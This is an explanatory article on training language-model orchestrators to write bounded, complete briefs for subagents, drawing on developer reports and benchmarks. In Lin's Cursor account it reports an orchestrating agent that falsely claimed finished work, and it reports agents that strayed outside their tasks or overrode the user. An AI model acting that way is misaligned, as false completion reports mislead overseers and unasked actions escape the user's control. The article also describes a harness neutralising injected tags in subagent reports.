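# Training language-model orchestrators to write bounded, complete task specifications for subagents

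## Orchestrators, subagents and the instruction that passes between them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces what comes next. Developers turn such a model into an agent by letting it call tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and feeding the results back to it until it finishes a task. In many current systems, several agents share the work. One instance of the model, the orchestrator, splits the job into parts and writes an instruction, the brief, for each part. Other instances, the subagents, carry out the parts and return written reports. The orchestrator then combines the reports into an answer for the user. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the models, holds their standing instructions, supplies their tools and starts a subagent when the orchestrator calls for one. Developers also call the orchestrator a lead agent, main agent,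 root agent or supervisor, and the subagent a worker or executor.

### One request from start to finish

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) published the record of one run in *SearchSwarm*, a project on training models to delegate web research. The user posed a riddle about a road in eastern Australia, a partly built motorway that once had another name, cost just over 1.5 billion dollars, and had opened its first northern section by late 2025. Its lead builders had earlier finished the first stretch of a national rail upgrade. The orchestrator broke the question into seven clues and, before running any searches itself, sent out three subagents in parallel, each with its own group of clues. Each subagent started with an empty conversation and searched the web independently. All three identified the road as the Coomera Connector in Queensland.

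The orchestrator then checked the reports against the clues and found that one clue did not quite fit. The consortium building the road was a different body from the one that had built the railway, and only one company, Fulton Hogan, belonged to both. The orchestrator sent out two more subagents, one to look into the contractors and the other into the state premier's funding promise. In a brief of a little over a hundred words, it asked the first subagent whether Fulton Hogan had led the railway venture, whether it led the road consortium and who else belonged to that consortium. It also suggested five searches and asked for detailed findings on the leadership of both ventures. The brief did not include the user's question. The subagent concluded that Fulton Hogan led both, in a report with more than a dozen numbered sources. The orchestrator used this and the second report to write the final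 answer, which was correct, matched the clues to sources and gave reasons for rejecting four other roads.

Coding agents work the same way on a smaller scale. *Subagents*, a programmer's guide by Willison, describes a request he made to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He wanted the page on his website that displays edits to show the changed characters in a darker colour. Claude Code first wrote a brief for a subagent, telling it to find the templates, scripts and styles behind that page and listing directories and keywords to try. The brief didn't mention the darker colour, but the subagent didn't need that detail to find the code, and its report gave the orchestrator the file and line numbers it needed to start editing.

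### Why developers delegate

At every step, a model works from the whole conversation so far, including the user's messages, its own reasoning, and every search result or file that a tool has returned. The context window is the limit on how much of this it can take in, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Willison says leading models have a limit of about 1,000,000 tokens but often do better on benchmarks below 200,000. A long task can therefore go wrong well before the window is full. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, uses "context pollution" to mean that test logs and exploration notes bury the useful information, and "context rot" to mean that performance declines as less relevant material piles up.

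Delegation keeps bulky reading out of the orchestrator's context. Lan and colleagues gave their orchestrator a window of 128,000 tokens and each subagent a window of 64,000. The three subagents in the first round of the motorway run could together have filled 192,000 tokens, more than the orchestrator could hold, while adding only three reports to its context. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that this saving is the main value of a subagent and matters more than speed, though he bases the argument on a single incident and calls the work exploratory. The orchestrator's plan also has to be protected. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens.

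Speed is still a reason to use subagents. Subagents running in parallel finish in the time the slowest one takes, while a single agent would need the sum of all their times. They use more computation, since each does its own reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for programmers, advises staying with one agent when each step depends on the one before, or when several agents would compete to change the same thing.

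### The information boundary

Lan and colleagues give the set-up a notation that makes the central fact easy to state. Let $H$ be the orchestrator's history, meaning the user's question and every thought, action and result up to the moment of delegation. From $H$ the orchestrator writes a brief $b$. The subagent's run is then

$$H^{\text{sub}} = (b, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \dots, (\tau_S, a_S, o_S), r),$$

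where $\tau$ is a piece of reasoning, $a$ an action such as a search, $o$ the result of that action, and $r$ the report at the end. The run depends on $b$ and has no access to $H$. When it finishes, the harness adds $r$ to the orchestrator's history as it would add the result of any other tool call. Nothing else in $H^{\text{sub}}$ crosses over.

Given the brief $b$, the subagent's report $r$ does not depend on the history $H$, so $p(r \mid b, H) = p(r \mid b)$. Suppose one user asks for a list of possible suppliers and adds that nobody should contact them yet, while a second user asks for the same list without that restriction. If the orchestrator writes the same brief in both cases, the two subagents will be equally likely to email a supplier. A more capable subagent may guess more cautiously, but it will be equally cautious for both users.

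Information is also lost when a subagent reports back to the orchestrator. If a subagent that opened every source and one that guessed write the same report, the orchestrator cannot tell them apart. Lan and colleagues try to reduce this problem by requiring a source for every important conclusion in a report, so the orchestrator can at least open the source and check.

The equation is exact only for a subagent that shares no workspace with the orchestrator and starts with nothing except the brief. Real products relax these conditions. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, a subagent's context normally "starts fresh" but is not empty. The subagent gets its own standing instructions, its tool definitions and, by default, a file of notes about the project. It does not get the orchestrator's conversation, tool results or standing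 instructions. A user's rule can therefore reach the subagent without the brief if it is in the project file, but not if the user only typed it into the conversation. The subagent in SearchSwarm also has standing instructions, but they are the same for every subtask and so carry nothing from $H$. Shared files can also give a subagent information about $H$ that is not in the brief, for example when it opens a document the orchestrator has just edited.

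Some harnesses let a subagent receive more than a task description. Bengre and Curme (2026), in *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness*, describe two modes in software from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. An "isolated" subagent, the default, receives only the task description. A "forked" one receives the orchestrator's whole conversation followed by the task description. Bengre and Curme recommend forking when a subagent continues work already under way, because it then doesn't have to read the same files again. They recommend isolation for a reviewer, whom the orchestrator's reasoning might bias, and for several researchers working in parallel, because forking would copy the entire history for each of them. OpenAI's multi-agent interface lets the orchestrator send a running subagent further messages, or give it another task after it reports. The orchestrator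 can use these messages to correct its instructions, but it still has to write each correction, and it can only correct omissions that have been noticed.

### Bounded briefs and complete briefs

A brief can be bounded or complete without being both. A bounded brief states what lies outside the subtask, what the subagent may touch and when it should stop. A complete brief contains everything the subagent needs to do the subtask as the user wants it done.

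Suppose a user's online shop has a checkout page that keeps timing out, and the user mentions that some customers still use version 2 of the shop's app. The orchestrator traces the fault and delegates the repair. It might write, "Fix the timeout we found. Edit only the checkout file, leave the database alone, and stop when the existing tests pass." This brief is bounded but incomplete, because the subagent doesn't know what "we found" or that version 2 matters. Or the orchestrator might write, "The checkout page gives up after one second, but the payment provider often takes three. Make it wait five seconds, and keep the page working for customers on version 2 of the app." This brief gives the subagent what it needs for the repair but is unbounded, because it doesn't say whether the subagent may rewrite the payment code, publish the change to the live site or repair other slow pages.

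The two properties overlap wherever the user has set a limit. If the user had said that nothing may go live before Monday, a brief that left this out would be neither bounded nor complete. Completeness also depends on what else the subagent receives. Bengre and Curme offer "Update the retry logic based on the timeout issue we identified" as a sensible brief for a forked subagent, which can find the timeout issue in the conversation it has inherited. The same brief would be as incomplete as the first checkout brief if it were sent to an isolated subagent.

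By these definitions, the brief about the motorway contractors is closer to complete than to bounded. It has three precise questions and describes the result, but it sets no stopping point. The SearchSwarm harness supplies one by capping each subagent at 50 turns. On BrowseComp, a test of questions whose answers are hard to find online, a noticeable share of subagent runs reached that cap, though the difficulty of the questions may explain much of this. When a subagent can only read web pages, the main harm from an open-ended search is wasted tokens. A subagent that can delete files or send messages could do more serious damage without limits.

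### The brief as an instruction

The harness in SearchSwarm delivers the brief to the subagent as a user message. Developers train models to act on user messages, so the brief carries authority. *Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that a Claude orchestrator acts as operator, user or both for its subagents. (An operator is a business or person who builds a product on the model.) The subagents' reports do not have the same authority. The orchestrator should treat a report, including any instructions in it, as information to weigh rather than commands to follow. Anthropic's coding harness helps by scanning each report for text that imitates the harness's own tags or the start of a new turn in the conversation, and neutralising it before the orchestrator reads it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that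 OpenAI also assigns an authority level to each instruction its models receive.

A mistake in a brief can therefore lead to a wrong action, not just confusion, because the subagent has good reason to carry out the instruction and no copy of the user's words to check it against. Clear wording doesn't prevent this, since "Delete the old customer records" is equally clear whether or not the user asked for it.

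### How training changes a model

A harness can include standing instructions to write good briefs, as SearchSwarm's does at some length. Training changes the model itself by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probability it assigns to each possible next token, so that some continuations become more probable and others less. Two training methods matter for delegation.

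Supervised fine-tuning uses example transcripts that the developers have selected. For each token in an example, the training procedure checks what probability the model gave to that token and adjusts the weights to raise it. Written as a quantity to minimise, with $\theta$ for the weights, this is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \sum_j \log p_\theta\big(a_t^{(j)} \mid \text{all text before it}\big),$$

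where $a_t^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th token of what the model wrote at step $t$. Lan and colleagues sum only over text that a model wrote and leave out whatever its tools returned, so that the model does not learn to recite web pages. For an orchestrator's transcript, this means that the training covers the briefs and skips the reports. In a subagent's transcript the brief is given text and the report is what the model learns to produce. Nothing in the formula measures whether a brief was any good. The model learns to write briefs like those in the examples, so the quality of the result rests on how the developers chose them.

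Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. The model tries a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward $R$, and the procedure makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. In the simplest version, each attempt changes the weights in the direction

$$R \cdot \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \text{all text before it}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \cdot)$ is the probability the model gave to the action it took and $\nabla_\theta$ marks the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. If $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successes. In practice developers usually subtract an average score from $R$, so that below-average attempts become less probable. No one has to supply a model transcript, which is the attraction of the method, but someone has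 to supply a reward, and the model will learn whatever raises it.

The easiest reward to obtain is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result was right. Lan and colleagues report that the team behind the Kimi models trained an orchestrator by reinforcement learning while keeping the subagents' weights fixed. This still leaves the problem of working out which of many decisions led to the result (credit assignment). The motorway run contained five briefs and ended in a right answer, so the simplest outcome reward would have given all five the same weight, including any the orchestrator didn't need.

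## What developers reported when delegation was vague

Anthropic's Research feature answers open-ended questions by sending several subagents to search at once. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that the lead agent in early versions could write briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and that subagents often misread such briefs or ran exactly the same searches as each other. In the semiconductor example, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

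All three subagents interpreted the brief reasonably. The phrase didn't specify which shortage the user cared about or which subagent should cover what, and a subagent had no way to find out that another was already running the same searches. The lead agent couldn't step in because it waited for the whole batch of subagents to finish before continuing.

Early agents also did more work than some questions needed. Some launched 50 subagents for a simple query, while others searched endlessly for sources that did not exist or kept going after they had enough to answer. Anthropic's engineers found several such problems by running the system's exact prompts and tools in a simulation and watching the agents step by step.

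The developers fixed the delegation through the lead agent's prompt, which now requires it to give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The prompt also ties effort to difficulty. A simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities. The delegation rules were in the harness and didn't change the model's weights, so a developer using the same model in a different harness would have had to rewrite them or copy them from the example prompts that Anthropic published.

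### What the better briefs were worth

Anthropic reported that the multi-agent system, with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent ran its searches one after another and failed, while the lead agent split the companies among subagents and got the right answers.

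The multi-agent system also used far more tokens. By Anthropic's count, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many as the single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp results, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The 90.2% gain was measured on a different evaluation, but the BrowseComp finding makes it likely that a good part of that gain came from using more tokens, and that a system with mediocre briefs would have had some of it too.

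These are the company's own figures, and Anthropic gave neither the scores behind the percentage nor the number of questions. The comparison is also between a whole system and one agent. Isolating the effect of the briefs would have required an ablation that ran the same models on the same token budget, once with short briefs and once with detailed ones, and Anthropic reported none. Its automated grader scored the finished output for accuracy, citations, completeness, quality of sources and sensible use of tools, but had no criterion for the briefs. The 90.2% is evidence that delegation can improve research results, but it gives very little information about how much of the improvement depends on the wording of the briefs.

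### Cognition's argument against parallel agents

Anthropic warned in the same post that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does. A day earlier, Yan (2025) had made a much stronger claim in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, arguing that developers should by default rule out designs in which subagents work in parallel without seeing each other's decisions. Yan works at Cognition, a competitor that makes the coding agent Devin.

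His example is a request to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The orchestrator asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first misunderstands and builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look as if it belongs in a game and doesn't move like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine two parts that don't fit together.

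Yan thinks copying the user's request into each brief is not enough, because in a real product the request has usually grown over several turns, and the orchestrator has read files and run tools before dividing the work. Any of those details could change what a subtask means, so he would give each subagent the full record of what the agents have done so far. Even with that record, two subagents running at the same time may both understand that they are making Flappy Bird and still draw in different styles, because every action involves small decisions that nobody has discussed.

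The misread background is an ordinary case of an incomplete brief. The clash of styles is harder to prevent, because the orchestrator would have had to choose the style before anyone had drawn anything. It could do that for a small game, but in a large codebase many decisions come up only when a programmer reaches them, so no one can write them into a brief beforehand. Yan and the people who would answer him with better briefs disagree on this point, and who is right depends on how many of a particular job's decisions the orchestrator can foresee.

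Yan concedes that the Flappy Bird thought experiment may seem contrived, but he has better evidence from 2024, when many models were bad at editing code. Developers, including those at Cognition, had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often made the wrong edit because of very slight ambiguities in the description. The large model had already chosen the edit, so the failure came entirely from the instruction and how the small model interpreted it. Yan says that by 2025 a single model more often chose and made the edit in one step.

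His alternative was one agent with one continuous context. For jobs too long to fit, he suggested a separate model that compresses the history into key details and decisions, which he called hard to get right. Compressing a history is hard for much the same reason as writing a brief, because both require choosing the details that will matter later. He approved of how Claude Code used subagents at the time. It ran them one at a time, usually to answer a question, and did not let them write code.

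### What Cognition changed its mind about

Ten months later Cognition was running multi-agent systems itself. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still objected to several agents writing code in parallel but reported success with systems in which one agent makes the changes and the others contribute information or judgement.

The best-supported case is code review. Once Devin has written a set of changes, a separate agent inspects them, and Yan reports that it finds an average of two bugs per set, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, although Yan had earlier advised sharing everything. He explains that a reviewer with a short context reasons better and will question choices that the coding agent took for granted, including mistakes in the user's instructions. But the reviewer doesn't know what the user asked for, so the coding agent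 has to check each comment against the user's instructions. Otherwise, the two agents can loop, do work outside the task or override the user.

Cognition also let a cheaper model consult a stronger one on difficult points, and found vague questions useful there. Yan recommends sending the stronger model the entire context with a question as broad as "what should I do?", because a narrow question leaves out whatever the weaker model has missed. Results were still disappointing when the cheaper model was Cognition's own SWE-1.5, which was poor at judging when to consult the stronger model and what to ask. Yan regards this as a training problem.

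Yan comes closest to describing faults in briefs when discussing Devin's newer ability to act as a manager that divides a large task among child Devins. Managers that had learned to delegate on small tasks gave overly prescriptive instructions, which caused problems when the manager didn't know the codebase well. They also assumed that the children had information that only the manager had. Children didn't report discoveries that were relevant to the other children, which Yan attributes to models never having trained in situations that required it. Cognition worked on each fault separately and was still working on all of them in April 2026.

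The over-prescriptive manager shows that a long, specific brief can still be bad if it dictates a method the manager had no basis for choosing. The child agent needed the manager to state the purpose and limits of the job, but it could read the code for itself.

### Hundreds of agents on one codebase

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried the kind of parallel writing that Yan distrusts. Its engineer Wilson Lin assigned agents to build a web browser from scratch, and they wrote more than a million lines of code in close to a week. Lin first described the project in January 2026 in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, then covered the designs that had failed in *Towards self-driving codebases* in February.

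The first multi-agent design had no orchestrator. Agents of equal rank chose their own work and recorded it in a shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, so 20 agents produced only as much as one to three would have. Replacing the locks with a simpler scheme reduced the waiting, but still no agent was responsible for the whole, and the agents chose small, safe changes and left the difficult parts alone.

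Lin then gave the agents separate roles. A planner set out the work, an executor assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This worked better, but its speed was limited by the slowest worker. A later version merged the planner into the executor, which then had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge results and decide when the job was done. It began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and report that it had finished when it hadn't. In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and writes no code. It can pass part of the project to a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for that part. Workers take single tasks, each with its own copy of the code and no knowledge of the larger system, and return a report covering the work done, concerns and deviations.

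Some workers still went outside their tasks. Lin at first required the code to be completely correct before any agent could save a change to the shared version. One small error anywhere then stopped everyone, and many workers left their assignments at once to fix it and got in each other's way. He dropped the requirement, accepted a small and steady rate of errors, and suggested a clean-up pass before release. Better-worded boundaries might not have solved this, because under the old rule a worker could not finish its own task while someone else's mistake remained.

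The clearest examples of vagueness in Lin's account are the instructions people gave the system as a whole. Agents told to implement the specifications for web pages worked at length on obscure features that hardly any page uses. Agents told to build the browser from scratch still used outside libraries for parts they could have written. Lin's team corrected this in a later run by listing the libraries agents must not use. Nobody had mentioned speed, and agents neglected it until they had explicit instructions and enforced time limits.

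These instructions sit one level above a brief, but they matter more in a system like this than with a single agent because the root planner divides up whatever it received, its subplanners divide it again, and an omission at the top reaches hundreds of workers. Lin found that a prohibition such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than a reminder to finish things, and that asking for "20-100 tasks" produced far more ambitious plans than asking for "many". He also warned that listing specific tasks implicitly lowers the priority of anything left off the list. He offers all of this as experience, without figures.

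An experiment at Anthropic the same month shows that some overlap has little to do with wording. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler without an orchestrator. He gave a few agents particular jobs, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation, but left most of the division of work to the agents. Each started in a fresh environment, usually chose the next obvious problem and claimed it by creating a small text file. This was enough to divide the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one.

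The parallel work broke down when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is one enormous task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault lay in that selection, so agents could look for different bugs in different files. Even 16 excellent briefs for "make Linux compile" would not have prevented the problem, because the work could not be divided among the agents until Carlini built the new test.

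Carlini's project cost just under $20,000 and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux, though new features often broke existing ones near the end. Two months later, Yan mentioned both the browser and the compiler and pointed out that such projects have a simple test of success, which most commercial software lacks. Carlini's account supports Yan's point, since he spent most of his effort on the tests because an agent with a faulty test would solve the wrong problem.

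### Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents

By October 2026 Anthropic was advising many business customers to remove subagents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes companies that give each department or type of problem its own subagent under an orchestrator, so that the software mirrors the organisation chart. One company had a dozen specialists inside a customer-facing agent and struggled to keep a consistent tone, and the extra steps slowed every reply. The Japanese edition, *エージェントの構築* (2026), adds that details often disappear when agents pass work to each other, and that large companies can end up with hundreds of overlapping subagents and no clear owner. Each team tests its own part, and no one is responsible for testing the whole.

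The recommended replacement is a single agent with "skills", sets of instructions for particular jobs that the agent loads only when it needs them. The agent that already has the conversation then gets the specialist knowledge too, so nobody has to write a brief. In an earlier Anthropic guide, *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, Shazal and Koen (2026) explain why this suits shopping. The orchestrator holds the customer's cart, preferences and conversation, and a return may need the order history, the current cart and the product catalogue together. A complete brief would have to include much of that each time. They say each handover can use several times the tokens and adds seconds of delay.

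Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations:

- a single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up;
- several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the system can throw away afterwards;
- one agent struggles to choose the right tool, or its standing instructions conflict.

The 2025 research system still serves as an example of good use. Another guide, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, describes the subtasks that benefit most from a separate context. They generate roughly 1,000 tokens or more, most of them irrelevant to the main job, and have clear criteria for what to extract. Typically, a subagent might read a customer's whole order history and return the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. A brief for such a subtask can be both short and complete.

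The October article's advice is more confident than its evidence warrants. It rests on comparisons across several customers' systems, for which Anthropic gives no scores. Shazal and Koen wrote in September that the single agent had "consistently" done better than subagents on quality, but the October article cites the same comparisons and says "frequently". The only figure for the gain is that one customer's single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent version. Merging subagents back into the main agent can also cause errors. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, a German trade summary, highlights a support agent that became faster but started answering a question about a delivery date itself instead of checking with the shipping specialist. Cornelißen also notes that the October article promotes Anthropic's own migration tools.

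### What accounts like these can establish

Developers' accounts are good evidence that a failure happens. Anthropic's chip searches and Carlini's 16 identical bug fixes came from different harnesses and different kinds of work, so duplicated effort is unlikely to be specific to one product. Cognition and Anthropic both sell agents, so neither had an obvious reason to invent faults in its own.

These reports don't establish how often the failures happen. Anthropic says that short briefs were "often" too vague, and Yan says that managers "default" to being too prescriptive, but neither gives a count. Anthropic's figure of fifty subagents is the size of one mistake, and nobody outside the company knows how often it happened. Lin's team at Cursor could have counted failures because it logged every message and action with timestamps, but Lin used the logs to find faults and published no rates.

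Developers tend to find faults that are easy to notice, such as two subagents running the same searches or code that doesn't compile. If a brief leaves out something the user asked for and the result still looks fine, the developer may never find out, so developers' accounts will undercount such omissions.

It is also hard to tell which fix worked. Lin switched from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's while he was redesigning his harness, and Yan says better models are one reason Cognition's newer systems succeed. Small tests make this harder. Anthropic began with about 20 queries and says this was enough to see the effect of early changes, which can raise a success rate from 30% to 80%. On 20 queries, that is a rise from 6 right answers to 16. A rise from 70% to 75% is a change from 14 to 15, and chance alone typically moves the score by about two. Most refinements to a working brief probably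 bring gains of the smaller size.

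## What a brief contains and what each part prevents

Many of the failures developers describe began when the orchestrator left something out of a brief. A brief can include nine kinds of information: the objective, the reason for the subtask, what the orchestrator already knows or has ruled out, the scope and its exclusions, the allowed tools and sources, the output format, an effort budget, a stopping condition, and when the subagent should ask questions or report back. Few briefs need all nine.

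### Twelve vendors, three subagents

A company buys software from twelve vendors. Before renewing the contracts, its lawyers want to know in which countries each vendor stores customer data. The user gives the orchestrator a file that lists the vendors and adds that nobody should contact them. The orchestrator starts three subagents and sends each the same vague brief:

> Research our software vendors and find out where they keep customer data. Be thorough.

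None of the subagents has the file, so each one searches the company's website, finds a page naming its six biggest vendors and looks up those six. Together they make 18 lookups and learn nothing about the other six vendors.

Suppose instead that the orchestrator opens the file and gives each subagent four vendors. The first subagent receives this bounded brief:

> Find out in which countries Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood store their customers' data. The user's lawyers will use the answer to decide which contracts to renew, so leave a gap rather than guess. Birch moved its data centre in March, so ignore anything older than that. Two other subagents are researching the remaining eight vendors, so leave those alone. Use only the vendors' own websites and published contracts, and do not contact a vendor or open an account. For each vendor, return the countries, the web address and the sentence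 that supports the answer, or "not found". Make at most 20 searches, and stop as soon as all four have a supported answer. If a vendor now belongs to another company, report that instead of researching the new owner.

Its nine sentences supply the nine parts in order. Two formulas measure the difference between the briefs. Let $V$ be the set of vendors the user asked about and $L_i$ the set of those vendors that subagent $i$ looks up. Then

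$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|L_1 \cup L_2 \cup L_3|}{|V|}, \qquad \text{duplication} = 1 - \frac{|L_1 \cup L_2 \cup L_3|}{|L_1| + |L_2| + |L_3|}.$$

Under the vague brief, coverage is 6/12 = 0.5 and duplication is 1 − 6/18 ≈ 0.67. Under the bounded briefs, the subagents make 12 lookups, coverage is 12/12 = 1 and duplication is 1 − 12/12 = 0.

An orchestrator needs both numbers. Coverage would be perfect if each subagent checked all twelve vendors, but duplication would be 0.67. If each checked a single different vendor, duplication would be zero but coverage only 0.25. An orchestrator may also duplicate work on purpose, giving every vendor to two subagents to catch mistakes. Both formulas count lookups whether or not the answers are right, and both need a list of items to count. Nobody can write down $V$ for "research the semiconductor shortage", so overlap and gaps are harder to detect in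 open-ended research.

The bounded brief is about ten times as long as the vague one and saves the three subagents six lookups in total. The orchestrator had to open the file before writing the bounded brief. Much of the work of writing such a brief is finding out what there is to divide.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Without a clear objective, a subagent may answer a related but different question. One subagent might read "where they keep customer data" as asking for a cloud provider, and another might read it as asking for a country. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, uses a second model to grade how well each orchestrator delegates. Its grading instructions list roles such as "help me think" and "check this" as failures, along with subtasks too broad for one helper. According to *Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin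 course slides, a role name such as "researcher" doesn't specify what success looks like or what the subagent should leave alone.

The reason for a subtask matters when the subagent meets a case the objective doesn't settle. Suppose Cedar stores its live data in Ireland and its backups in Singapore. A subagent that knows lawyers are reviewing the contracts will probably report both, while one given only the question may stop at Ireland. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of delegation in office and research work, puts "clear motivation and rationale" first among the things an orchestrator must include. A simple search can do without a reason. The subagent that looked for the code behind Willison's web page would have found the same files without one.

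If the orchestrator leaves out what it has learned, the next subagent repeats old mistakes. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose orchestrator does none of the work itself and creates a new subagent for each subtask. In the paper's tests on command-line tasks, each subagent starts in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, without anything the previous subagent installed. The prompt therefore tells the orchestrator to list the steps that worked, so the next subagent can repeat them, and the approaches that failed, so it can avoid them.

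In the vendor example, a missing scope leads to duplicated work and gaps. Ding and colleagues wrote a reference plan for each task in their test. The plan for a literature survey gives each of five subagents one paper, then has one subagent write the spreadsheet and another write the slides, because agents that write to the same file at the same time overwrite each other's work. Under the plan, the orchestrator must give a paper's title and identifier instead of referring to "paper row 3", since the subagent can't see the table. If a brief omits an exclusion, the subagent can also take an action the user never approved, such as emailing a vendor.

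A subagent with no guidance on tools and sources uses whatever it finds first, which could be an old comparison site if the question is about data storage. Ding and colleagues list "wrong tool use" and "capability mismatch" among the ways delegated work departs from the task. In a sample brief for finding out why a PDF is out of date, UT Austin allows text searches and file reading in two directories and rules out searching the entire home directory.

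The output format matters because the orchestrator sees only each subagent's final report. Without an agreed format, the three vendor subagents might return a table, an essay and a verdict that a vendor "complies with European law". That verdict leaves out the country, and the page that gave it was lost with the subagent's context, so somebody has to look it up again. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users to specify what the subagent should return and in what format.

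An effort budget limits how much work the subagent may do, and a stopping condition defines when it has enough. UT Austin's sample brief combines them: "Stop after one falsifiable cause or 12 minutes." Without the condition, a subagent that finds the cause in two minutes may use the other ten to look for more. The time limit keeps a subagent from searching indefinitely for a cause that doesn't exist. In one run that Ding and colleagues describe, five subagents researched separate topics, and a sixth then took 70 steps to turn the results into a document. A single agent had done the whole job in 51 steps. They blame the decision to delegate the writing, which a budget would not have corrected, though a tight limit would have exposed it sooner.

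Finally, a subagent that meets something the brief doesn't cover can either guess or report back. Ruan and colleagues let a subagent finish with the status "partial" and a list of what worked and what failed. Subagents in the MS-Eval harness must report a broken tool rather than try to repair it, and continue with the other tools.

Smith's 1980 contract net protocol, designed for networks of cooperating computers, dealt with some of these problems before the work began. One machine announced a task, with a description of which machines were eligible and a deadline for replies. Others bid for it, and the first machine awarded the contract to a suitable bidder. A machine that was wrong for the task didn't bid. An orchestrator's harness usually starts the subagent at once, so the subagent can't turn down a job it is unable to do. The nearest substitute is permission to return early with an unfinished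 result.

### How current schemas divide the parts

A schema is the set of fields that an orchestrator fills in when it calls a subagent. Ruan and colleagues use four: an instruction (the objective and success criteria), a context, a set of tools and a model. Gao and colleagues also use four, but one is a role description, and everything else about the subtask goes into a single field, the "local context or subtask prompt". In MS-Eval, the orchestrator picks a type of subagent and writes one block of text. Its standing instructions require the text to be self-contained and cover motivation, background, constraints and scope, and the expected deliverables with their acceptance criteria.

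| Part | AOrchestra | SwarmBench | MS-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | instruction field | subtask prompt | requested in the text |
| Reason | no place | no place | requested in the text |
| Known or ruled out | context field | local context | requested in the text |
| Scope and exclusions | no separate place | no separate place | requested in the text |
| Tools | field, in one of three tests | field | fixed by type of subagent |
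| Output format | no separate place | no separate place | requested in the text |
| Effort budget | 50 steps for every subagent | limits on the whole run | 100 steps for every subagent |
| Stopping condition | success criteria | no separate place | acceptance criteria |
| When to report back | subagent's standing prompt | no separate place | subagent's standing prompt |

In each call, the AOrchestra orchestrator records why it is delegating in a "reasoning" entry, such as what earlier attempts found and what is still missing. The harness doesn't pass this entry to the subagent, but doing so would require only one more field.

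In Ruan and colleagues' formal description, the subagent works from the instruction and context alone. In their published prompts for two of the three tests, however, the harness also includes the user's original question "for reference", so the subagent can check a poor brief against it. Yan's objection that a real request grows over many turns hardly applies to these tests, because each task arrives as one complete message.

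Claude Code splits a brief between a file and a message. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documentation, a developer who keeps needing the same kind of worker defines it once, in a file with a name, description, list of tools, model and standing instructions. The orchestrator's message then contains only what is specific to the job. OpenAI's Codex documentation describes the same pattern. A custom agent's file holds a name, description and instructions, and can also set the model, reasoning effort and sandbox. The user's request should state how to divide the work, whether to wait for every subagent and what to return.

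*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), an independent guide, reduces a brief to outcome, context, boundaries and evidence. Evidence means what would show that the work is correct, which is more than an output format. The supporting sentence for each vendor is evidence in this sense. A bare list of countries would satisfy the format but give the lawyers nothing to check.

### What the harness can check

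A harness can check the tools, model and subagent type in a call before the subagent starts, because they come from known lists. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code rejects a call that names no subagent type if the session has no general-purpose subagent to fall back on. The harness can also count steps and withhold tools while the subagent runs, then inspect its report afterwards. UT Austin suggests that each subagent return a small structured receipt with a status, a claim, the evidence, the commands it ran, its open questions and the location of its output file. A script can then reject a receipt with no evidence before another agent uses any tokens on it.

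The objective, reason, background and most exclusions are free text. A harness can require that a field isn't empty, but an orchestrator can still fill a mandatory "reason" field with "needed for the task". Only a reader who has seen the user's request can judge whether the objective matches what the user wanted, and the subagent usually hasn't seen it.

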